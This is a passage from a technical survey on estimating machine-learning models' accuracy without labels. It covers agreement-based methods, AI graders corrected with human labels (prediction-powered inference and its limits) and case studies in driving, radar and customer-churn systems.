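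Choosing settings by their results on the test shifts can also make a method's error look too low. Aries had an average error of 2.6 points with 10 groups, 0.6 with 50, 1.4 with 100 and 1.6 with 150. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 because it did best on these corruptions, so the error on new data is probably higher than 0.6 points. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose a different combination of three methods for each task and measure. If they used results from the same shifts to choose, their 3.1-point error is optimistic too.

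A tester with labelled data from several earlier shifts can partly avoid this problem. For example, a tester with data from five hospitals can use four to choose a method and its settings, measure the error of the accuracy estimate on the fifth, and repeat this with each hospital held out in turn. The largest of the five errors is a more cautious guide than their average to the error at a sixth hospital.

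## Experiments on estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Estimates based on one network's outputs tend to count confident mistakes as right answers. A second model can expose some of these mistakes by giving a different answer. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from how often several models agree on unlabelled inputs. How well this works depends mainly on how often the models make the same mistakes.

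### Three classifiers with independent errors

Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question about each input, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one is wrong tells us nothing about the others. Classifiers i and j, with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

This is the same as

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

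Suppose A and B agree on 74% of inputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p_A − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The other two equations give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The tester has to rule this out by assuming that each classifier beats chance. Two classifiers would not be enough, because 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

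Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, trace the idea to Dawid and Skene (1979). They extend it from counting right and wrong answers to estimating log loss, for a model that combines three "views" of each input. The views must be independent once we know the correct label, but the target data need not resemble the source data. The method still cannot identify which class is which from unlabelled data, which would look the same if the meanings of 0 and 1 were swapped, so it picks the matching of classes to labels that gives the lowest loss.

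To test their method, Steinhardt and Liang built each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. The method estimated the loss accurately even after they dimmed parts of the images. But this construction guarantees independent views, which real data rarely provide. They call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their approach.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

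Now suppose a tenth of the inputs are smudged and all three classifiers get them wrong. Their errors are independent on the rest, where their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% as before. The smudged inputs add to the agreement, so the same calculation gives estimates that are much too high.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 90.4% |
| B | 72% | 82.9% |
| C | 63% | 74.0% |

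Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to allow for shared errors. With N classifiers, there is an unknown error rate for each classifier and a joint error rate for each group of classifiers, making 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations relate them to the agreement rates. Many solutions therefore fit, and they chose the one in which the errors are as close to independent as possible.

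One experiment used NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Four classifiers judged whether a phrase belonged to a category, for example whether "Monongahela" is a river. Each used different evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. Across 15 categories with about 20,000 phrases each, the estimated error rates were off by 0.5 points on average. When the estimates used only three of the classifiers and assumed that their errors were independent, they were off by 2.8 points, and some of the estimated error rates were impossible.

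Even these classifiers, which NELL's designers had tried to make independent, erred together roughly eight or nine times as often as independence predicts. The estimates could still be accurate because errors were rare in many categories. If two classifiers are each wrong on 3% of phrases, then even at nine times the rate independence predicts, both are wrong on only 0.8%. In a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 with four.

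Choosing the most independent solution does not help with the smudged inputs, because the inflated accuracies fit the three agreement rates with no dependence, so the method would choose them. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper with the same main title, adds logical constraints between categories. For example, if nothing can be both a city and a fruit, a classifier that puts one phrase in both categories must have made a mistake, whatever the other classifiers predict.

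### Two training runs of the same network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained a network twice, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. The two copies disagreed on new inputs about as often as each was wrong, so the rate at which they agree serves as the estimate of accuracy.

This is surprising because two copies that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on between 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, and 20%, if they never err on the same input. Jiang and colleagues call the relation the generalisation disagreement equality, and prove that it holds on average if the ensemble of all networks that the training procedure might produce is calibrated.

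For example, if 80% of training runs classify each photograph in a group as a cat and 20% as a dog, two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the group. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the photographs really show cats. A random run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the group.

The table gives averages over 100 copies of ResNet18, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

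| Difference between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies trained on the same images shared more mistakes, so agreement overstated their accuracy by about 3 points. These test images came from the source distribution, but Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, agreement approximately equalled accuracy except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

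A tester needs target labels to check whether the ensemble is calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the tester most needs the estimate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) also found that calibration deteriorated on two shifted image collections. Agreement still ranked models well there, and its rank correlations with true accuracy were 0.93 and 0.98, but accuracy estimates can be far off even when the ranking is good. In the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, plain agreement had an average estimation error of 14.9 points over 18 groups of shifts, the largest among nine earlier methods.

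### Agreement-on-the-line

The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets showed that accuracies on old and new data often lie on a straight line, but finding the line took labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line. The two relations, for networks h and h′, are:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of h) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of h) + b

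Φ⁻¹(target agreement of h and h′) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement of h and h′) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches percentages near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks and measure their accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the source and on the unlabelled target.
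3. Fit a straight line to the transformed agreement rates.
4. Put each network's source accuracy into the equation for that line.

Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of source inputs agree on 76.6% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 95% of source inputs agree on 84.5% of target inputs. The slope a is then about 0.8 and b about −0.3. A network with 92% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 79.5%.

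A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular network agrees with each of the others on the target, and needs at least three networks. Baek and colleagues tested both versions with at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for the rebuilt ImageNet set. The table gives some of the results. R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The last three columns are average estimation errors in percentage points.

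| Target data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
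| Tumour tissue, other hospitals | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife, other cameras | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method was less accurate on the tumour and wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Because agreement can be measured without labels, a tester could have detected the problem without them. This is an advantage over ATC, which has no such check.

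The warning is not fully reliable. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement lay almost exactly on a line, but its slope differed from the slope for accuracy, and the average error was 3.9 points. Like any check without labels, the warning also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule.

The slopes for agreement and accuracy seem to match only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, agreement often lay on a line, but its slope differed from the slope for accuracy. Nobody has fully explained why the slopes match for neural networks.

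A developer with only one network can use checkpoints from its training instead of many separate networks. Accuracy estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet set.

### Models that start from the same weights

Many developers now take a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it by training it a little further for their task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether fine-tuned copies of one foundation model differ enough for the method to work. If the copies make nearly the same mistakes on the target data, the agreement line is too high and the method overestimates accuracy.

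The researchers varied one random choice at a time. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of true performance, so an estimate of 84% when the true value is 80% counts as a 5% error.

| What differs between the copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
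| Random tenth of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Only randomizing the last layer's starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that for networks trained from scratch, using different training data brought disagreement closest to the error rate. A way of varying the copies that works for one kind of training may therefore fail for another.

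The researchers also combined fine-tuned language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. ALine-S had a smaller error than ATC on 14 of 16 image and text shifts. Its errors ranged from 0.4% to 14.2%, after the researchers had removed shifts on which agreement did not closely follow a line. The method was unreliable when they used different foundation models without fine-tuning. This limits its use for today's language models, which many people only prompt.

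### Adding an outside model

Li, Zhao and colleagues use a foundation model as a second opinion on the network under test. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement-discrepancy bound also uses a second model, but trains it to disagree. The method of Li, Zhao and colleagues, called FRAP, instead tries to make the second model's answers stand in for the missing labels:

1. Run the tested network and a general image-and-text model, such as CLIP, on the unlabelled target images.
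2. Choose a temperature for the general model that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of the tested network.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. For each class, multiply the tested network's probability by the averaged probability, and add up the results to get a score.
5. Set a threshold for this score on labelled source images, as ATC does for confidence, and count the target images that fall below it as errors.

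Suppose the tested network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the general model gives it 0.3, with "dog" the only other class. The weights are 0.9/1.6 and 0.7/1.6, so the averaged probability of "cat" is about 0.64. The score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.61. If both models had given "cat" 0.9, the score would have been 0.82. A wrong prediction made with high confidence can therefore score below the threshold if the general model disagrees.

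With CLIP as the second model, FRAP was best on six of the 18 groups of shifts. Its average error was slightly lower than COTT's (6.5 points against 6.7), but only because of the four CIFAR groups, some of which have the unusual baseline results described earlier. Averaging the published figures for the other 14 groups gives 6.9 points for FRAP and 5.2 for COTT.

When the team replaced CLIP's outputs with random probabilities, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. Most of FRAP's performance therefore seems to come from the tested network's own confidence and the threshold, rather than from CLIP. Treating the general model's answers as correct labels gave larger errors, 10.3 points for CLIP and 9.2 for SigLIP, a similar model.

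The temperature also affects the error. SigLIP's average error was 5.7 points with a fixed temperature, lower than any result in the main comparison, but 7.3 points with the temperature chosen in step 2. The team leaves open how to choose the best second model for a new task.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

All these methods need the models' errors to overlap by the right amount. In the yes-or-no case, if two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

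disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

The three-classifier calculation assumes that ρ is zero. The generalisation disagreement equality holds only if ρ is (0.5 − e)/(1 − e), which is 0.44 for an error rate e of 10% and 0.29 for 30%.

Recent measurements show correlations well above zero between models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the team controlled for company and other shared features. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI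 Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more mistakes, based on 130 models and comparing only those from different developers.

Some of this overlap could come from errors in the answer key, since models that give the same correct answer would all appear to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme values. Only 5.5% of the reference answers looked suspect, and removing them hardly changed the shared error.

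In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models had to choose the better of two answers, so the yes-or-no formula applies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The table shows the formula's results for three equally accurate models at these correlations.

| True accuracy | Error correlation | Estimate if errors are assumed independent | Estimate from plain agreement |
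|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 0.07 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 0.42 | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 0 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 70% | 0.07 | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 85.8% | 75.6% |

When the correlation between models' errors is 0.42, an estimate that assumes independent errors misses almost half the errors of a model that is 90% accurate. Using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate happens to work well in that case, but the estimate is almost 7 points too low when the correlation is 0.07. A tester therefore has to know the correlation to choose between the methods, and measuring it requires labelled data.

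Using more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as graders and found that their errors were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that pairwise correlations understate how often all the models in a group are wrong together. In a pool of 15 leading models, the average pairwise correlation was 0.46, but it would have to be 0.88 to explain how often all 15 were wrong. The 0.88 estimate is based on only 16 questions.

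A majority vote cannot replace labels either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Mixing leading and open-weight models takes advantage of the low correlation between the two groups, but it does not provide the three independent models that the original calculation requires. At least two of any three models would come from the same group, and models within each group share more errors.

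A tester also cannot safely reuse a correlation measured on another task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The measures and possibly the model versions differ, but a tester who took 0.12 as a general property of the pair would have badly overestimated how strongly their agreement on a forecast suggested that it was accurate.

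## Studies of AI graders corrected by human labels

Most of the methods so far need a fixed list of possible answers, but language models usually generate free text, and many wordings can be correct. "Paris", "It's in Paris" and "the French capital" all correctly answer "Where is the Louvre?", and nobody could list every good explanation of a contract clause in advance.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that rules for scoring open-ended answers are extremely hard to write, and that measuring word overlap with a reference answer also works poorly. They had language models grade the answers, either by scoring one at a time or by choosing the better of two. This is much cheaper than human grading, but the models make mistakes. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems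 either treat the grades as the truth or apply rough corrections.

### How grading errors distort a score

Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the share of its answers that pass is

p = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

For a model with 80% accuracy, the reported score is 76% + 4% = 80%, which is correct because the grader wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes. For a model with 50% accuracy, the reported score is 47.5% + 10% = 57.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Grading more answers would not reduce this bias.

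Because the bias varies between models, it can also change their ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a grader can reverse the ranking completely. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. When a model and the grader are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so the grader marks it correct. Model A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and model B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

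An AI grader can agree with people on most answers and still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader matching the correct marks on 85% of answers can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by 15 points.

A grader's error rates also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples shown to the grader. Showing mostly accepted examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 points on MSVD-QA, two sets of questions about videos. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejected answers, the grades stayed close to the human consensus.

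### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can measure the grader's bias on a small sample of human labels and subtract it from the grader's estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea to predictions from any machine-learning system.

Let gᵢ be the grader's mark for answer i and hᵢ the human mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The tester has the grader's marks for N answers, and both kinds of mark for another n answers drawn at random from the same population. The estimated accuracy is

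(1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ)

Suppose the grader passes 57.5% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 and find that 100 are right. The grader failed 5 of the right answers and passed 20 of the wrong ones, so the human marks minus the grader's marks average (5 − 20)/200, or −7.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 57.5 − 7.5 = 50%.

The estimate is unbiased because the grader's error cancels out. The average of the grader's marks has expected value p, and the average of h − g over a random sample has expected value θ − p. These sum to θ, regardless of the grader's accuracy or the sample size.

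This argument fails if the human-labelled answers are not a random sample. For example, if people check only answers that users complained about, they measure the grader's error on those answers, which may differ from its error on the rest. The argument also fails if the grader has learned from the labels used to correct it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that reusing a predictor's training data for the correction made the confidence intervals too narrow on house-price data.

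### How the grader affects the variance

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

The first term is small when the grader has marked many answers. The second depends on how well the grader's marks match the human ones. The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that Var(h − g) is the rate at which the grader and the humans disagree, minus the square of the grader's bias. In the example, this is 0.125 − 0.075² ≈ 0.119, compared with a variance of 0.25 for the human marks alone. The standard error is 2.5 points. Without the grader, 200 human labels would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and it would take about 400 to reach 2.5.

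When the grader's marks match the human labels poorly, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) prevents this by multiplying the grader's marks by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With unlimited AI-graded answers, the best λ is Cov(h, g)/Var(g), where h is the human mark and g is the grader's. The estimate is then as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels without the grader, where ρ is the correlation between h and g.

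The table shows what 100 human labels are worth with the example grader and unlimited graded answers.

| True accuracy | Share of answers passed | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 209 labels | 236 labels |
| 80% | 80.0% | 200 labels | 229 labels |
| 95% | 91.3% | 85 labels | 150 labels |

The same grader is much less useful for the most accurate model. Few of that model's answers are wrong, so the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the variation in its grades. In practice, the tester has to estimate λ from the human labels, which adds some error when there are few labels.

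### Human labels saved in experiments

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on three tasks by hiding most of the labels in existing datasets. It measured the effective sample size, which is the number of labels needed to reach the same precision without the method.

- **ImageNet classifiers:** The team used each network's own confidence in place of a grader's marks, so the method amounted to average confidence with a correction from labelled images. The effective sample size rose by about 50%, which means a third fewer labels for the same precision.
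- **Models that predict the effects of protein mutations:** The gain was again about 50% with a tuned λ. With λ = 1, the estimates were worse than those from the labelled data alone.
- **Chatbot Arena:** The team used 16,000 human choices between answers from 20 language models. Adding grades from a language model raised the effective sample size by 20% to 35%, depending on the grader. This saves about 17% to 26% of the human labels.

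Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied comparisons between machine-translation systems. The share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores for the same pair of translations. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the labels, and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half.

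When they used only a language model's grades, they also found that the nominal 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with 20 to 200 human-labelled examples, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone. In separate simulations with small samples, however, the standard significance test for the corrected estimate too often gave a significant result when there was no difference.

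The correction can also be used for more complicated measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score applies to the whole list of results for a query.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels any correction of this kind could save. They assume that every mark is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and uses only the two sets of marks. Under these assumptions, they prove that no method has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. A human label combined with the AI grader's marks is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone.

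Their main result is that if a grader agrees with the correct marks at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Each human label is then worth at most two labels used without the grader, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of answers.

To see why, suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 answers, so a grader that meets the condition makes at least 50 mistakes. The most useful grader possible would fail all 50 wrong answers and also 50 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, and half of those it fails are wrong. The remaining variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for human labels alone, so each human label used with the grader is worth 1.9 labels without it. For a model with accuracy b, the same calculation gives a factor of 2b, which approaches two only when the model is nearly perfect.

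The limit matters most to developers testing a new model that is at least as good as any available grader. A test that would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with one. The limit narrowly applies to the grader in the earlier table, which agrees with people on 94.25% of the answers from the 95% accurate model. With that grader, each expert label is only as useful as 1.5 labels without a grader.

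The gains in their experiments were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU's exam questions, the gains were below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers, they sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

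A better grader can further reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit on this reduction rises to a factor of four if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model being tested, and to a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A language model may be a much better grader than its own answers suggest if grading is easier than answering, for example when it only has to compare an answer with a reference solution.

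### Correcting with the grader's error rates

Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. If the grader passes a share s of right answers and f of wrong ones, then

accuracy = (share passed − f)/(s − f)

In the first example, this gives (57.5 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 50%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula with eight recent language models, each grading the other seven. The correction needed fewer human labels than random sampling in only 6 of 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images. The largest reduction in labels, 31%, came when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, it graded 84% of the answers correctly, but the correction needed four times as many labels as random sampling. GPT-5.5 was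 right on 80.5% of the questions, so marking every answer correct would have been almost as accurate.

Much of this poor result comes from the formula, which uses human labels only to estimate s and f. It ignores the share of right answers in a random human-labelled sample, which is itself an estimate of accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. At these rates, the formula needs about four times as many human labels as random sampling, while prediction-powered inference with the best λ would need about a fifth fewer than random sampling. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against AI graders in general.

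The formula is attractive because a tester can measure s and f once and reuse them for other models, but this is risky. Suppose model A is 80% accurate and the grader has its usual rates, passing 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Model B is only 75% accurate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader passes 40% of them, along with the same 95% of correct answers. The grader then passes 81.25% of B's answers, and correcting this with A's rates gives an estimated accuracy of 81.7%, which wrongly ranks B above A.

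Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the grader, s − f was 38 points for one model and 9 for the other. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f for each model before trusting a comparison. Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem because it uses human labels for each model's own answers, which also makes it more expensive when there are many models to compare.

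### Using grades to choose the sample

A tester can also use the grader's scores to decide which answers people should label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested stratified sampling. They divided the answers into ten groups by score and sampled answers for people to label from each group in proportion to its size. The estimate uses only the human labels, so it needs no fitted correction.

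On three collections of human preferences between answers, stratifying by score reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score groups. Correcting the estimate without score groups reduced it by 5% to 38%. Combining the two methods added little because both use the same information from the scores. After stratification, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.0% to 3.5%, and corrections fitted to the available labels slightly increased it.

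Stratification worked especially well for AttributedQA, a test in which 19 systems answered questions and cited evidence. For one system, it cut the squared error by two-thirds, more than the factor-of-two limit would allow. The limit may not apply to this task, because checking whether a passage supports an answer is probably easier than finding both the answer and the passage.

Liu and colleagues also tried taking more labels from groups where the scores suggested greater uncertainty. On AttributedQA, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost 1, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people judged that the evidence supported only 77% of its answers. Sampling in proportion to group size is safer because it does not depend on how well the grader's scores reflect its chance of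 being wrong.

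## Case studies of accuracy estimates in working systems

A case study tests an estimation method on one organisation's own problem, with its own data, costs and delays. It can show that the method is practical there and reveal faults that benchmark designers did not anticipate, but not how reliable the method is in general, because other organisations may be very different. Organisations also seldom publish failed trials, so the published cases probably look better than a typical trial. Many of them replay recorded data with known labels instead of following a system in live use.

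### Skipping labels for familiar road scenes

Hyundai's network for self-driving cars assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface. To label such an image, a person has to colour in each object. At Google's public prices, labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600 with three people labelling each image.

Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, tested how many images Hyundai could leave unlabelled. They ranked images by surprise, which measures how far the network's internal outputs lie from those on the training data. Their version of the score needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix S of the training outputs for a class:

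surprise(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

Here α(x) is the list of internal outputs for pixel x. If a single output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, a value of 16 gives a surprise of 3. Scoring ran at about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the older likelihood-based version.

The team had labels for all 2,186 test images, so it simulated leaving the least surprising ones unlabelled and accepting the network's answers on them as correct. When it skipped half the images in this way, the network did badly on fewer than 5% of the skipped ones for vehicles, lanes and road markings. "Badly" means that the predicted and true areas overlapped by less than half of their combined area.

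Kim and colleagues call this inaccuracy negligible, but it always makes the network look better than it is. If the network fails on 5% of the skipped half, the measured failure rate is 2.5 percentage points too low. If the network fails on 10% of all images, the measurement therefore misses a quarter of the failures. Labelling a small random sample of the skipped images would correct this with little extra work.

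### Radar on a changing sea

A radar detector has to distinguish the echoes of ships and buoys from those of waves, which change with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* used 71 recordings made off the Chinese port of Yantai over three days in November 2022. The targets were two buoys, passing cargo ships and one simulated target that the researchers added. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. All the recordings had labels, but the researchers used those from the other 70 only to check the estimates.

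They tested two estimators, POT and TPOT. POT's formula reduces to the COT calculation described earlier, which assigns labels in the source proportions, and TPOT adds a threshold, as COTT does. The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points, with equal weight for each range of true error rates. Recordings on which detectors failed badly therefore count for more than they would if every recording had equal weight.

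| Classes | Average confidence | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

The detectors' confidence often stayed high when they were wrong, so average confidence and ATC missed many of the worst failures. POT and TPOT did much better, but they assume that the class proportions stay about the same. That may be reasonable for recordings of the same buoys a few hours apart, but a working radar also has to detect ships that come and go, which can change the proportions.

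Suppose half the training echoes contain a target, but only 10% of the new ones do, and the detector classifies all of them correctly with full confidence. POT still has to label half the new echoes as targets, so it gives 40% of all the new echoes a label to which the detector assigned zero probability. POT therefore estimates an error rate of 40%, although the true rate is zero.

### Customers and data faults changing together

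A company's customers can change in the same week that its data system breaks. Importance weighting handles only the first kind of change and optimal transport only the second, as the example of the music-streaming service showed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* combines corrections for both:

1. Use system logs to find which data faults have occurred and how often. For example, age may be missing from 60% of current records.
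2. Copy the faults onto older, labelled records, by deleting age from 60% of them and filling the gaps as the working system does.
3. Weight the older records so that their unaffected features match those of current customers.
4. Run the model on these records and measure its weighted accuracy.

When some of the streaming service's data were missing, the combined method's average error was 3.0 points for accuracy, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Its error for the F1 score was 6.8 points. The researchers added the faults to real data and gave the method a list of which ones had occurred. The errors grew when they left some faults off the list.

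The researchers also replayed twelve weeks of the service's data, in which the labels showing who had left became available after 37 days. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, and the combined estimate missed the fall. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. A company relying on the estimate would have learned of the fall only when the labels arrived, about five weeks later.

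The method also estimates how much each repair would help. In week 6, a failure to match customers with their profiles affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a mistake in the payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

### Fraud labels that arrive months later

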